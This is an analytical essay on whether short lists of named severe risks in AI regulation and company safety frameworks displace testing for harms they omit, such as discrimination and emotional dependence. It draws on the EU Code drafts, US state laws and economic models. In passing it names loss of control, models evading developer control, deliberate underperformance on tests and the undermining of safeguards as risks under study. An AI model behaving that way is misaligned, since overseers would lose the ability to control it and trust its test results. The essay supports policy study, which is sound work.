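# Do lists of named risks in AI rules steer testing away from harms they leave out?

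## The risk lists in AI rules and how they lead to tests

AI laws, codes of practice and company safety policies mostly deal with severe risks by listing a few, usually weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models that escape human control. Developers must then assess their most advanced models for the listed risks. People disagree about whether such lists lead developers to look less hard for other harms, such as discrimination or users' emotional dependence on chatbots. They also disagree about whether a list written in 2023 or 2025 will still determine what companies measure years later.

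The dispute is hard to settle because a company's published test results don't show why a harm went untested. The list may have omitted it, so that staff and money went elsewhere. Or nobody may know how to measure it. A tester can check fairly quickly whether a model finds a known software flaw, but finding out whether long use of a chatbot leaves people lonelier takes human subjects and months. Or the company may never have cared about the harm, regardless of the list.

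Here, an unlisted harm is one that a given rule does not name as a risk developers must assess. Whether a harm is unlisted therefore depends on the rule. For example, manipulation of the public is on the European list but not the Californian one.

### Evaluations, system cards and frameworks

Most of these tests are capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do. Testers give the model a set of questions or a practical task, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and score the result, often against human experts' results. They also try to get the model's best performance, because a weak result may only mean that they prompted it poorly. Other methods include red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour, and uplift studies, which compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model's help.

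Companies describe their testing in two kinds of document. A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a set level. A system card, also called a model card, describes the tests and safeguards for a particular model. Outsiders learn most of what they know about company testing from system cards. This makes the question hard to study, because a company may run tests that it never publishes, and a new legal duty to publish can make the card longer even if the company runs no new tests.

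### What the lists name

The American lists begin in July 2023, when leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House that included red-teaming their models before release. The testing was to cover biological and cyber risks as well as societal harms such as bias. Executive Order 14110, issued on 30 October 2023, defined a class of powerful "dual-use" models by the serious security risks they could pose. Its examples were CBRN weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), cyberattacks and the evasion of human control. The order required developers of such models to report red-team results to the federal government. President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025.

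California then wrote a list into statute. SB 53, which the state enacted in September 2025, turns on the term "catastrophic risk", and the definition, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, has two parts. The harm must be large: a single incident has to kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or cause property losses above $1 billion. And the model must have contributed to it in one of three ways:

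- by giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The single-incident requirement leaves out any harm that builds up across millions of separate conversations, however large the total. The oversight condition also excludes some cyberattacks. On a plain reading, the clause does not cover a billion-dollar attack in which a criminal gang directs a model step by step, because humans supervised the model's conduct. Manipulation appears only where it amounts to extortion or theft by false pretence.

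New York has since replaced its own definition of the harms covered by its RAISE Act with California's "catastrophic risk", as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes. The governor signed the act on 19 December 2025 and the amendment that made this change on 27 March 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The definition in the New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* matches SB 53's almost word for word, including the exceptions, one of which covers information already publicly accessible in similar form. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that the attorney general had announced a dedicated enforcement unit and that registration for large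 developers had opened.

The European list is longer and looser. The EU AI Act obliges providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the EU Code) offers them a voluntary way to show that they comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called its safety chapter the clearest articulation to date of how the EU expects developers to test their models. The drafters of that chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, named four specified systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

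- CBRN: enabling attacks or accidents, including by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors";
- loss of control: people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence: enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance through automated discovery of software flaws;
- harmful manipulation: enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

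These entries cover more than their American counterparts. The European cyber entry covers models that only help a human attacker, and the CBRN entry covers accidents. None of the four sets a minimum number of deaths.

The newest US federal list has one item, cyber capabilities. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026 and printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to build a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The order rules out any mandatory licence. The White House completed the voluntary framework in August,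 and *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) described it as a test of hacking capabilities. The framework's text was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns* (2026), so outsiders could not check whether the final version covered other risks.

Federal testing covers somewhat more than the order does. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models before release under voluntary agreements with major developers. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), CAISI focuses on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Brianna Rosen of IAPS, a think tank on AI policy, called the order's focus on cyber understandable. But she wanted the government also to consider CBRN capabilities and the acceleration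 of research by autonomous AI, so that it would not lose sight of other risks. Her concern is with what the government can see rather than what companies test. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that narrow criteria for covered models could leave gaps, and described a shift in federal policy from AI safety towards AI security. It also pointed to bills that would require testing before deployment for certain models.

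| Risk or feature | EU Code | California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Attacks and accidents | Expert-level help with a weapon | Not named |
| Cyberattacks | Enabling large-scale attacks | Only attacks by a model without meaningful human oversight | Advanced cyber capabilities |
| Loss of control | Named | Evading developer or user | Not named |
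| Harmful manipulation | Named | Not named | Not named |
| Minimum size of harm | None for the four named risks | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | None |
| Catch-all clause | Yes | No | No |
| Legal force | Voluntary route to compliance with a binding law | Binding | Voluntary |

Cyberattack is the only risk on every current list, but each text covers it differently, so a developer who tested for exactly what each one covers would run different tests. No list requires developers to assess discrimination, harm to privacy or mental health, or damage to democratic debate, although the European entry on manipulation partly covers the last of these.

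### From a named risk to a test under the EU Code

The EU Code gives the fullest account of what happens after a risk goes on a list. Its safety chapter requires a full assessment at least before a model reaches the market, and lighter tests throughout development and use. Comparing cyber offence, which is a specified systemic risk, with harm to public mental health, which is not, makes the procedure easier to follow.

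Under Measure 2.1, the developer first identifies the risks that its model poses, in two ways. The four specified systemic risks are included automatically, so cyber offence is covered before anyone has examined the model. The developer must search for any other risks by compiling a list of candidates under five broad headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Samwald and colleagues supply examples that it must draw upon, including public mental health, non-discrimination, privacy, the environment, economic security, concentration of power and sexual abuse material. The developer must also take account of past incidents and of information from the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. This search is the Code's catch-all clause, though whether developers use it seriously is a separate question.

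The developer next checks whether each candidate has the three essential characteristics of a systemic risk. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models; it must have a significant impact on the EU market; and that impact must be able to spread at scale through the chain of businesses and users that build on the model. A developer that preferred not to study mental health could argue that much weaker chatbots also foster dependence, so the risk is not specific to the most advanced models. The AI Office could reply that the Code treats a risk's growth with a model's reach as a sign that the risk is systemic. But reach is only a contributing characteristic, and the developer makes the first judgement. Cyber offence is not open to this argument. The line between the two routes moved while the Code was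 being drafted, and for a harm near that line the difference in burden is considerable.

The remaining steps apply to the risks that the developer has identified. For each risk, Measure 2.2 requires scenarios describing how the harm might come about, such as a criminal group using the model to find and exploit flaws in hospital software. The developer then gathers outside evidence, runs evaluations that are at least state of the art, models the path from capability to harm, and estimates how probable and severe the harm is. The evaluations must include open-ended testing meant to find unexpected behaviour. The estimate may be a number or a grade such as "moderate", so a risk without a settled metric can still be assessed. One of the chapter's recitals also invokes the precautionary principle for risks on which scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment.

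The developer also needs a rule for deciding when a risk is too high. Measure 4.1 provides for risk tiers, which must be measurable and defined by what a model can do. At least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. For cyber offence, a tier might be the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help. The developer must use tiers for the four specified systemic risks, but may use other criteria for any other risk that tiers do not suit. For every risk that has tiers, it must also estimate when its future models will pass the highest tier reached so far. Defining measurable tiers and forecasting when models will cross them requires benchmarks, so the Code creates steady demand for benchmarks on the four specified risks and weaker demand for other risks.

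The developer uses the tiers to decide whether to proceed, and under Measure 4.2 it may do so only if it finds the risks acceptable, both individually and together. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. It then sends the AI Office a report with its reasons for proceeding, all relevant evaluation results, and at least five random samples from each relevant test. It must normally update the report every six months for its most capable models.

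If a developer leaves out mental health at the first step, the Code requires no scenario, evaluation, tier or forecast for it. The developer's report to the AI Office must still describe how it searched for further risks, which the regulator can challenge. The public may see much less, because developers publish only summaries, and only as far as is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. An omitted harm can still enter the process through incident reports, but only after it has hurt someone. Signatories must report serious incidents that their model led to, including serious harm to a person's mental health, within 15 days of learning of the model's involvement, and must take those incidents into account when they next look for risks.

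The California and New York laws lead to tests in fewer steps. A large developer, one with more than $500 million in annual revenue that trains models above a set amount of computing power, must publish a frontier safety framework describing how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards and reviews both before deployment. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, which can be part of a system card. Neither law prescribes a particular test, but both require the developer to follow its framework. In New York, the penalty for breaking it is up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations. Neither law has an equivalent of the European search for further risks. California provides for an annual review of its definitions of the models and companies subject to the law, but the review doesn't have to cover the list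 of risks. New York's yearly reports, due from 2028, are to include any recommended updates to the act as a whole.

### Displacement, neglect and added testing

A list of named risks could displace testing or add to it. Displacement occurs when listing some harms reduces testing for unlisted ones. This could happen if a company has a fixed number of evaluators and moves them to the subjects it must report on. Plain neglect looks similar, but the company would not have tested for the unlisted harm even without the list. Added testing occurs when a list leads to tests that nobody would otherwise have run, most obviously tests for the listed risks. Displacement and added testing can occur together. For example, a company might start testing for harmful manipulation because the EU Code names it, and drop a study of bias to fund the work.

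Neglect is the easiest of these to mistake for displacement, but the two have different remedies. If the list drew effort away from a harm, a longer or looser list should bring some of it back. If the company would not have tested for the harm even without the list, shortening the list would not help and might end tests that the list had secured.

Whether a list displaces testing for unlisted harms depends on how much of that testing a company would have done without the list. Year-on-year changes in the number of days or the share of effort can't show what it would have done. Suppose a company spends 100 working days a year on safety tests, 40 of them on unlisted harms. A list comes into force, and the next year the company spends 200 days, 50 of them on unlisted harms. The share spent on unlisted harms has fallen from 40 to 25 per cent, but the number of days has risen. If growing public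 concern would have pushed the company to 70 days on unlisted harms without the list, the list displaced 20. If it would have spent 50 anyway, the list displaced none. If it would have spent only 30, the list added 20, for example by prompting the company to hire a testing team that then also tested for unlisted harms.

Nobody can observe what companies would have tested without the list, and the history of these rules makes that harder than usual to estimate. The California and New York legislatures both recorded in their findings that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. Companies were therefore testing for several of the listed risks before the statutes existed, so a system card full of CBRN and cyber results after 2025 is weak evidence that the law led to those tests. A card with nothing on mental health is likewise weak evidence that the law drew testing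 away from the subject. Better evidence comes from cases where the list changed and other pressures stayed roughly the same, such as when drafters added or removed a risk, a president repealed an order, or a rule covered one company but not a similar one. Regulated sectors with a longer record than AI can supply more such cases, though car makers and hospitals under inspection differ from AI developers in ways that limit the comparison.

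## The view that lists draw testing away from what they omit

AI companies have a limited number of people who can test models for severe risks. Critics of short risk lists argue that requiring these people to test for the listed risks leaves them less time for everything else. They made this argument while independent experts appointed by the European Commission were drafting the EU Code, between late 2024 and July 2025. The successive drafts are public and show which risks the experts removed from the mandatory list and the reasons they gave.

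### From six mandatory risks to four

The first draft, published in November 2024, named six risks that developers would have to treat as systemic: cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control, the automation of AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. Developers could choose whether to add others, such as major accidents or large-scale privacy infringements.

Yacine Jernite objected to the list a month later in *EU AI Act* (2024), a summary of comments from Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Jernite thought the list gave too much weight to malicious users and speculative dangers, and nearly missed what Jernite expected to be the main source of harm, "immature or inappropriate commercial deployment at unprecedented scales". For example, faulty AI-written code might cause a global computer outage, or an office might rely on a model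 to decide who gets unemployment benefit. Jernite wrote that developers would put so much effort into the named categories that mitigations for better-evidenced risks were "likely to go under-resourced".

This is the plainest version of the displacement argument. Jernite was predicting what would happen before any company had to comply, and offered no figures on staff or budgets. Hugging Face also had an interest in the outcome, since it expected the list to burden small and open developers most. Still, the argument doesn't depend on Jernite's low opinion of the listed risks. Even if cyberattacks deserve far more testing than Jernite thought, the people who do that testing may have to give up other work.

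The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, of 19 December 2024, cut the list to five risks by merging the automation of AI research into "loss of human oversight". Discrimination stayed, but the entry now excluded intentional misuse. The manipulation entry still covered election interference but no longer mentioned loss of trust in the media. Even a listed risk could have little effect in practice. MediaLaws complained in its *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* that developers had "significant margin" to decide whether a model had reached the threshold for election manipulation.

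The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) made the largest cut in March 2025, moving discrimination to an appendix of other risks "for potential consideration". Its rewritten entry on manipulation focused on the distortion of people's decisions, gave large-scale fraud as an example and did not mention elections. The second draft had required risk tiers for every risk a developer identified, but the third required them only for the four still on the list.

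The drafters said they wanted the list to focus on risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. They considered some of the omitted risks serious but thought they were better handled by other laws, including the EU's data-protection and online-platform rules and the parts of the AI Act that cover finished AI systems. But those laws mostly bind whoever runs a system or platform, which may not be the company that developed the model.

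Eight of the AI Act's negotiators protested that month in a letter to Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen. Seven were current or former members of the European Parliament, from four political groups, and the eighth, Carme Artigas, had represented the Council under Spain's presidency. They wrote that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy was "now suddenly entirely voluntary". They called this narrowing of the Act "dangerous, undemocratic" and said it "creates legal uncertainty". They read the Act as using a model's capabilities or reach to decide whether it poses systemic risk, and as then requiring its developer to assess every such risk, including risks to rights and democracy. They accused the drafters of confusing this test for models with the test for which risks developers must assess.

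The legislators had a point about the Act's purpose, but its wording partly supports the drafters. Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models, and ordinary discrimination arguably isn't. "Entirely voluntary" was also an overstatement, because the third draft still required developers to select any other systemic risk that they could reasonably foresee and that was specific to those capabilities. But developers would judge for themselves which risks qualified, and a company is unlikely to volunteer to test for harm that it causes deliberately. Some of the legislators' examples involved such misconduct, including developers adopting extreme political positions or facilitating foreign interference.

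The final text reversed some of the earlier changes. Samwald and colleagues left discrimination off the mandatory list but turned the optional risks into examples that developers must draw on when looking for other risks. They also added public mental health and concentration of power, and restored a reference to democratic processes in the manipulation entry.

| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
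|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Automation of AI research | Mandatory, own entry | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Manipulation | Mandatory, including election interference and disinformation | Mandatory, including election interference | Mandatory, no mention of elections | Mandatory, with a reference to democratic processes |
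| Large-scale discrimination | Mandatory | Mandatory | For potential consideration | Example to draw on in the search for further risks |
| Privacy | Developers may add it | Developers must consider it | For potential consideration | Example to draw on in the search for further risks |

Discrimination was removed from the list before the list became binding. Its removal therefore eliminated a possible source of new tests but did not draw existing testing away from discrimination.

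### What a narrow definition leaves out

A list can name the right subjects and still miss serious harms if it defines them narrowly. Kasirzadeh (2024) made this case about company policies in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, mainly using the first version of Anthropic's safety framework, from September 2023. That version covered catastrophes arising from people misusing a model, for example to build CBRN weapons, and from models acting autonomously. It counted an event as catastrophic only if the devastation was "directly caused by an AI model" and on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars.

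Kasirzadeh pointed out that this definition leaves out harm that several models cause together. An attacker might divide a dangerous task among models that each passed their tests, or automation might spread through many sectors until the combined effect was catastrophic. The definition also leaves out indirect harm. AI-written misinformation, for example, could slowly destroy trust in democratic institutions without any one model directly causing the collapse of trust. A company that tests its own models one at a time would not discover either problem.

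Kasirzadeh also described the framework as a measurement model, meaning a way of inferring something unobservable from observable things. The company cannot observe catastrophic risk directly, so it estimates the risk from indicators such as scores on CBRN tasks. A danger with no indicator therefore cannot raise the company's estimate, however large it is. The company may then put a hazardous model in too low a safety level and release it with too few safeguards.

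These gaps in coverage could equally come from neglect. Nothing in Kasirzadeh's analysis suggests that Anthropic would have studied interacting models if it had never written a framework, and Kasirzadeh conceded that the simulations needed for such work might translate poorly to the real world. One proposed remedy was to add more frameworks alongside the existing ones. The EU Code has since taken up part of the criticism by requiring developers to consider, among other sources of risk, interactions with other AI models and the model's number of users.

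### How effort divides between listed and unlisted harms

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom set out the standard version of the argument about limited effort in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). They studied workers with several duties, only some of which an employer can measure well enough to reward. In the case of AI rules, the worker is an AI company, and its two duties are testing for listed risks and testing for unlisted harms.

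Let e₁ be the company's effort on listed risks and e₂ its effort on unlisted harms. The company gains w₁ from each unit of the first and w₂ from each unit of the second. The gains might be permission to launch, a better reputation or the knowledge that a product is safe. Putting a risk on a list raises w₁, because the company can now incur a penalty for neglecting it. Testing also has a cost:

½(e₁² + e₂²) + k·e₁·e₂

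The squared terms make each additional day of testing cost more than the last. The final term, k, lies between −1 and 1. Doing more of one kind of testing raises the cost of the other if k is positive and lowers it if k is negative.

The company picks the efforts that give it the largest gain after costs. At that point, the gain from a little more of each effort just equals its cost:

w₁ = e₁ + k·e₂

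w₂ = e₂ + k·e₁

The first equation gives e₁ = w₁ − k·e₂. Substituting this into the second gives w₂ = e₂(1 − k²) + k·w₁, and therefore:

e₂ = (w₂ − k·w₁) / (1 − k²)

The formula holds as long as it gives efforts of zero or more. The sign of k determines whether a list reduces testing for unlisted harms. Suppose a new list raises w₁ from 1 to 1.5 while w₂ stays at 1, so the company cares about unlisted harms as much as before.

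| k | Listed effort e₁, before → after | Unlisted effort e₂, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 → 1.33 | 0.67 → 0.33 |
| 0 | 1 → 1.5 | 1 → 1 |
| −0.5 | 2 → 2.67 | 2 → 2.33 |

With k at 0.5, total testing rises from 1.33 to 1.67 while unlisted testing halves. A company could truthfully report that it tests more than ever, even though work on listed risks has displaced half of its testing for other harms. If w₁ reached 2, unlisted testing would stop.

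In a laboratory, k is positive when the two kinds of testing need the same scarce resources at the same time. In the last weeks before a launch, both depend on the same evaluators and computing budget and face the same fixed date. The EU Code adds to this pressure by giving 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations, requiring qualified staff and adequate computing power, and usually calling for independent outside evaluators. These requirements apply to every risk a developer identifies, but only the four that the Code specifies are certain to be identified.

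Testing for listed risks displaces less of the other testing when both can use the same tools. Software that runs thousands of long simulated conversations to test for manipulation can, with some changes, also test whether a chatbot encourages dependence. Time probably matters too, since a company can't train new evaluators in the month before a launch but can hire them over a year or two. The displacement view is therefore most plausible soon after a list takes effect and at companies with few testers.

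The model also distinguishes displacement from neglect. If k is 0.5, w₁ is 1 and w₂ is 0.5, the company does no unlisted testing even before the list is introduced, so raising w₁ displaces none.

Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer who cannot measure one duty may do better to weaken the reward for the other. If regulators did the same in the example with k at 0.5, by undoing the increase in w₁, they would recover 0.33 units of unlisted testing but lose 0.67 units of listed testing. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how dangerous the listed and unlisted harms are. People who write lists often mean to concentrate effort. The EU drafters said that they removed needless evaluation work from their third draft so that developers could focus on "what really counts". In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI likewise explained that it set a high bar for severity so that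 the worst risks would receive "attention commensurate with their magnitude". Critics therefore have to show both that a list displaced testing and that the lost testing was worth more than the testing gained.

### Why an early list may persist

The multitask model describes a single decision, but an early choice can also shape later ones because people have built skills and equipment around it. Economists call this path dependence. Paul David (1985) used it to explain why the QWERTY keyboard survived: typists learned the layout, employers bought machines to suit the typists, and so more people learned it. W. Brian Arthur (1989) modelled the general case, in which a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. A small early lead, perhaps due to chance, can then become permanent even if the alternative would have been better in the long run.

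For testing, the work that matters is building the first good test for a harm. Suppose designing and validating a test takes 100 working days, and each later run takes 10. A company that already has a test for cyber offence needs 10 days to apply it to its next model, but would need 110 days to build and run a first test for emotional dependence. If the original list had named emotional dependence instead of cyber offence, these figures would be reversed.

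The EU Code reinforces this advantage in two ways. One qualification it suggests for evaluators is having designed a peer-reviewed or widely used evaluation method for the risk. That is hard to acquire for a harm that few people have measured, though the Code accepts equivalent experience in new fields. The Code also lets a developer skip independent outside evaluation of a risk if it shows, partly through scores on lightweight benchmarks, that its model is about as safe as an earlier one. A developer cannot use this exemption for a risk that has no benchmark.

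People soon build tools around a list. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an example safety framework in August 2025, a month after the final Code, based primarily on the Code's safety chapter. An older version followed the third draft. METR put the document in the public domain, so any developer can copy it. This saves a new company much work and makes the Code's way of dividing up risks the easiest to adopt.

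The lock-in is weaker than with keyboards, because a benchmark no longer distinguishes between models once they score near its maximum, and developers must then pay for a new one. The second draft of the Code excluded such saturated benchmarks from the state of the art. The gap would also be smaller for a company that plans ten models ahead (200 days for the new harm against 100 for the old one) than for one that plans only for its next launch.

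Persistence doesn't prove that the first choice was wrong. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis (1990) disputed the evidence that QWERTY had beaten a better keyboard, and cyber offence might have stayed on every list because it belonged there. But the EU drafters took the possibility of lock-in seriously, writing in the third draft that leaving room for additional risks would avoid "locking in an inappropriately small set of systemic risks".

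### The legal risk of looking

A company may also avoid testing for an unlisted harm because it fears what it would find. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, 2012) models a firm deciding whether to pay for information about its product's dangers. In the model, the firm risks less by investigating if the law lets it keep bad findings private. Requiring the firm to disclose whatever it learns helps customers make better use of the information that exists, but gives the firm less reason to acquire any.

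In a simplified example, a study of whether a chatbot harms vulnerable users costs $1 million and has a one-in-four chance of finding serious harm. A clean result is worth $2 million to the company in reputation. If the company may bury a bad result at no cost, the study is worth 0.75 × 2 − 1 = $0.5 million on average, so the company runs it. If the company must disclose a bad result and would lose $5 million by doing so, the expected value falls by 0.25 × 5 = $1.25 million, to a loss of $0.75 million, and the company does not run the study.

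The duty to test removes this choice for listed risks but not for other harms, where a company that tests and finds a problem may create evidence for regulators or for people suing it. The EU drafters met a version of this concern after their first draft proposed that the safety report on a model must match what the company used for its internal decisions. Some respondents objected, and the drafters wrote that legal departments might respond to the requirement by choosing to "require strict approval before staff research systemic risks". They removed the requirement from the second draft. Companies have an interest in lighter reporting, so the objection is weak evidence of what they would have done, but it closely matches the reasoning in Polinsky and Shavell's model.

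European law doesn't fully protect developers who remain ignorant of a harm. In the preamble to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the drafters stated that gaps in the Code do not relieve developers of their responsibility to assess and mitigate systemic risks. But the AI Act defines that term so loosely that a developer could argue a harm isn't systemic, as Theodoros Karathanasis warned in a paper summarised in Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP for GPAI*. Courts can also hold a company negligent for failing to discover a danger it should have known about. Where that threat is credible, companies have more reason to test for harms that a list omits, so the list draws less testing away from them.

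Shortening the list, as the staffing argument suggests, would free some evaluators. But if lawyers discourage a study because its results could become evidence, a shorter list would not make that study any less risky. Protection for companies that investigate in good faith, or a duty to investigate, would address the problem more directly.

### Measurable risks and listed risks

In the final mechanism, the choice of risks and the development of tests reinforce each other. People who write lists favour risks that someone can already measure. The rules then create demand for tests of the listed risks, so companies and researchers build better ones. When the list is revised, the same risks look the most measurable.

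The EU drafters openly explained in the second draft that they had chosen the listed risks partly by whether they could be assessed. Methods for assessing a risk had to exist or be reasonably possible to develop, and earlier work by developers or scientists should have shown that aspects of it could be assessed. The drafters also considered whether major international frameworks already recognised the risk. They dropped these practical considerations from the third draft, explaining that such things may change over time and differ between companies. But all four risks that stayed on the list had been on it when the considerations applied. The third draft also asked developers to try to express their estimates for these four risks as quantitative indicators, which creates demand for more measurement.

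OpenAI's framework of April 2025 shows the loop inside a company. It tracked a capability most closely, with tests before each covered release, only if the resulting risk met five criteria:

- **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
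- **Net new:** people could not bring about the outcome in the same way with the tools available in, for example, 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** the harm is felt at once, or nothing feasible can remedy it.

Three categories qualified for OpenAI's main list: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to a lower category, even though it thought nuclear risks were likely to be far more severe than radiological ones. One reason was that outsiders cannot fully study nuclear weapons development without access to classified information. The difficulty of measuring a very grave risk thus helped move it off the main list. OpenAI removed persuasion in the same revision, but because it judged that persuasion did not fit the definition of severe harm.

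Several of these obstacles apply to harm that builds up slowly across many users. Widespread emotional dependence on chatbots might in principle gravely injure thousands of people. But testers would struggle to predict it from a model's capabilities, and OpenAI could argue that the harm is not immediate and can be remedied.

The second criterion has a reasonable defence. OpenAI uses thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, and if no test can detect that a model has crossed a threshold, that threshold would never trigger those safeguards. Listing an unmeasurable risk could also lead companies to run a poor test and treat a good score as proof of safety.

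OpenAI also partly addressed this loop by creating "research categories" for capabilities that might contribute to severe harm but did not yet meet the criteria for the main list. It promised to develop better accounts of how these capabilities could cause harm and to invest in rigorous evaluations, after which a capability could move to the main list. The first five were long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance on tests, autonomous replication, the undermining of safeguards, and nuclear and radiological capabilities. A capability could therefore be included for research before anyone knew how to measure it, but only if OpenAI already believed that it might contribute to death or damage on the largest scale. OpenAI made no similar promise in the framework to develop measurements for discrimination or loneliness, although it said that it studied bias and users' emotional well-being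 elsewhere in its safety work.

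## The view that lists create testing that would not otherwise happen

Supporters of short lists agree with critics that evaluators, money and time are scarce. They conclude that rules should name a few risks and require tests for them, because a company that chooses its own subjects may pick tests that are cheap or make it look good. On this view, some tests for cyber offence or manipulation exist only because a rule names the risk.

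### Severity and the cost of testing

Automated tests cost little to repeat on each new model. OpenAI also provides for "deep dives", which can include laboratory studies in biology and red-teaming by human experts. Even within its own list, it puts biological tests ahead of chemical ones because biological weapons could do more damage. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the European Commission's research service, similarly recommended setting priorities among models. Every general-purpose model would get a cheap screening, and only the most capable ones, or those meant for uses such as medical diagnosis, would get the expensive safety tests.

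The severity argument applies this reasoning to harms. It is why OpenAI set its bar at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, though the company says its other safety work deals with many smaller harms. Anthropic (2026), in its *Advanced AI Framework*, made a similar case to governments in June 2026. It proposed that large developers should have to test for "a defined set of catastrophic risks":

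- biological weapons;
- offensive cyber operations;
- loss of control;
- automated research and development that could accelerate or amplify the other three.

Anthropic chose these because it considers the potential harm severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term. It expects the set may need to change as people learn more about what models can do.

The best reason to test for these risks before release is that the harm cannot be reversed. A company that discovers its chatbot gives bad tax advice can correct the model the following week, but nobody can undo the release of a pathogen that has begun to spread.

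Severity alone is still a poor guide to where the next day of testing should go. Suppose a day's work on biological risk cuts the chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people by one in a million. That day saves 0.01 lives on average. Now suppose a chatbot's replies to suicidal users contribute to 20 deaths a year, and a day's work on those replies would prevent one in a thousand of those deaths. That day saves 0.02 lives in the first year, twice as many, although the harm is far smaller. Nobody knows the true reduction in attack risk to within a factor of ten, so the biological work could easily save more lives.

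The threshold for which risks count is also a choice. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company meets Californian and European requirements, sets it at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. OpenAI also kept its older framework, so it now uses two dollar thresholds that differ by a factor of more than 100.

OpenAI's fifth criterion can exclude slow harms, because it requires a harm to be felt at once or be impossible to remedy. The rationale is sensible, since a harm that builds up over years leaves time to respond, but people can use that time only if somebody is measuring the harm. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, made this objection in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, arguing that a company should track risks "long before they become problems". Apart from the fifth criterion, Mowshowitz could find no technical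 ground in the criteria for leaving out persuasion. By contrast, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU Code counts a harm's speed and irreversibility towards treating it as systemic, but requires neither.

### Duties that a regulator can check

The enforceability argument draws on an older debate about how to write laws. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) compared rules, such as a speed limit, which settle in advance what people must do, with standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, which leave a court or an official to settle it afterwards. Rules usually take more work to write, but standards take more work to follow and enforce because each driver and each court has to decide what "reasonable" means. People are also more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out what it requires before they act.

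A duty to assess all serious risks is a standard, while a duty to assess cyber offence is closer to a rule. Under the general duty, a developer could submit thorough tests for offensive language and argue that its model posed no other serious risk. The regulator would then have to show otherwise, despite knowing less about the model than the developer. If the duty names cyber offence, the regulator can just ask for the cyber results.

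For Kaplow, the choice depends mainly on how often the law will apply. Let F be the extra cost of writing a rule, s the saving each time someone applies it instead of a standard, and n the number of times that happens. The rule is cheaper overall if:

n × s > F

Suppose that defining a duty to test for cyber offence takes 250 more days of expert work than writing a general duty, and saves developers and officials 25 days per model. The savings would equal the extra work after ten models. The chairs who drafted the EU Code's safety chapter assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. If each released two models a year, the Code would govern 10 to 30 assessments a year, enough to make up for the extra work within the first year. The net saving would still be much smaller than for a speed limit, which applies to millions of drivers.

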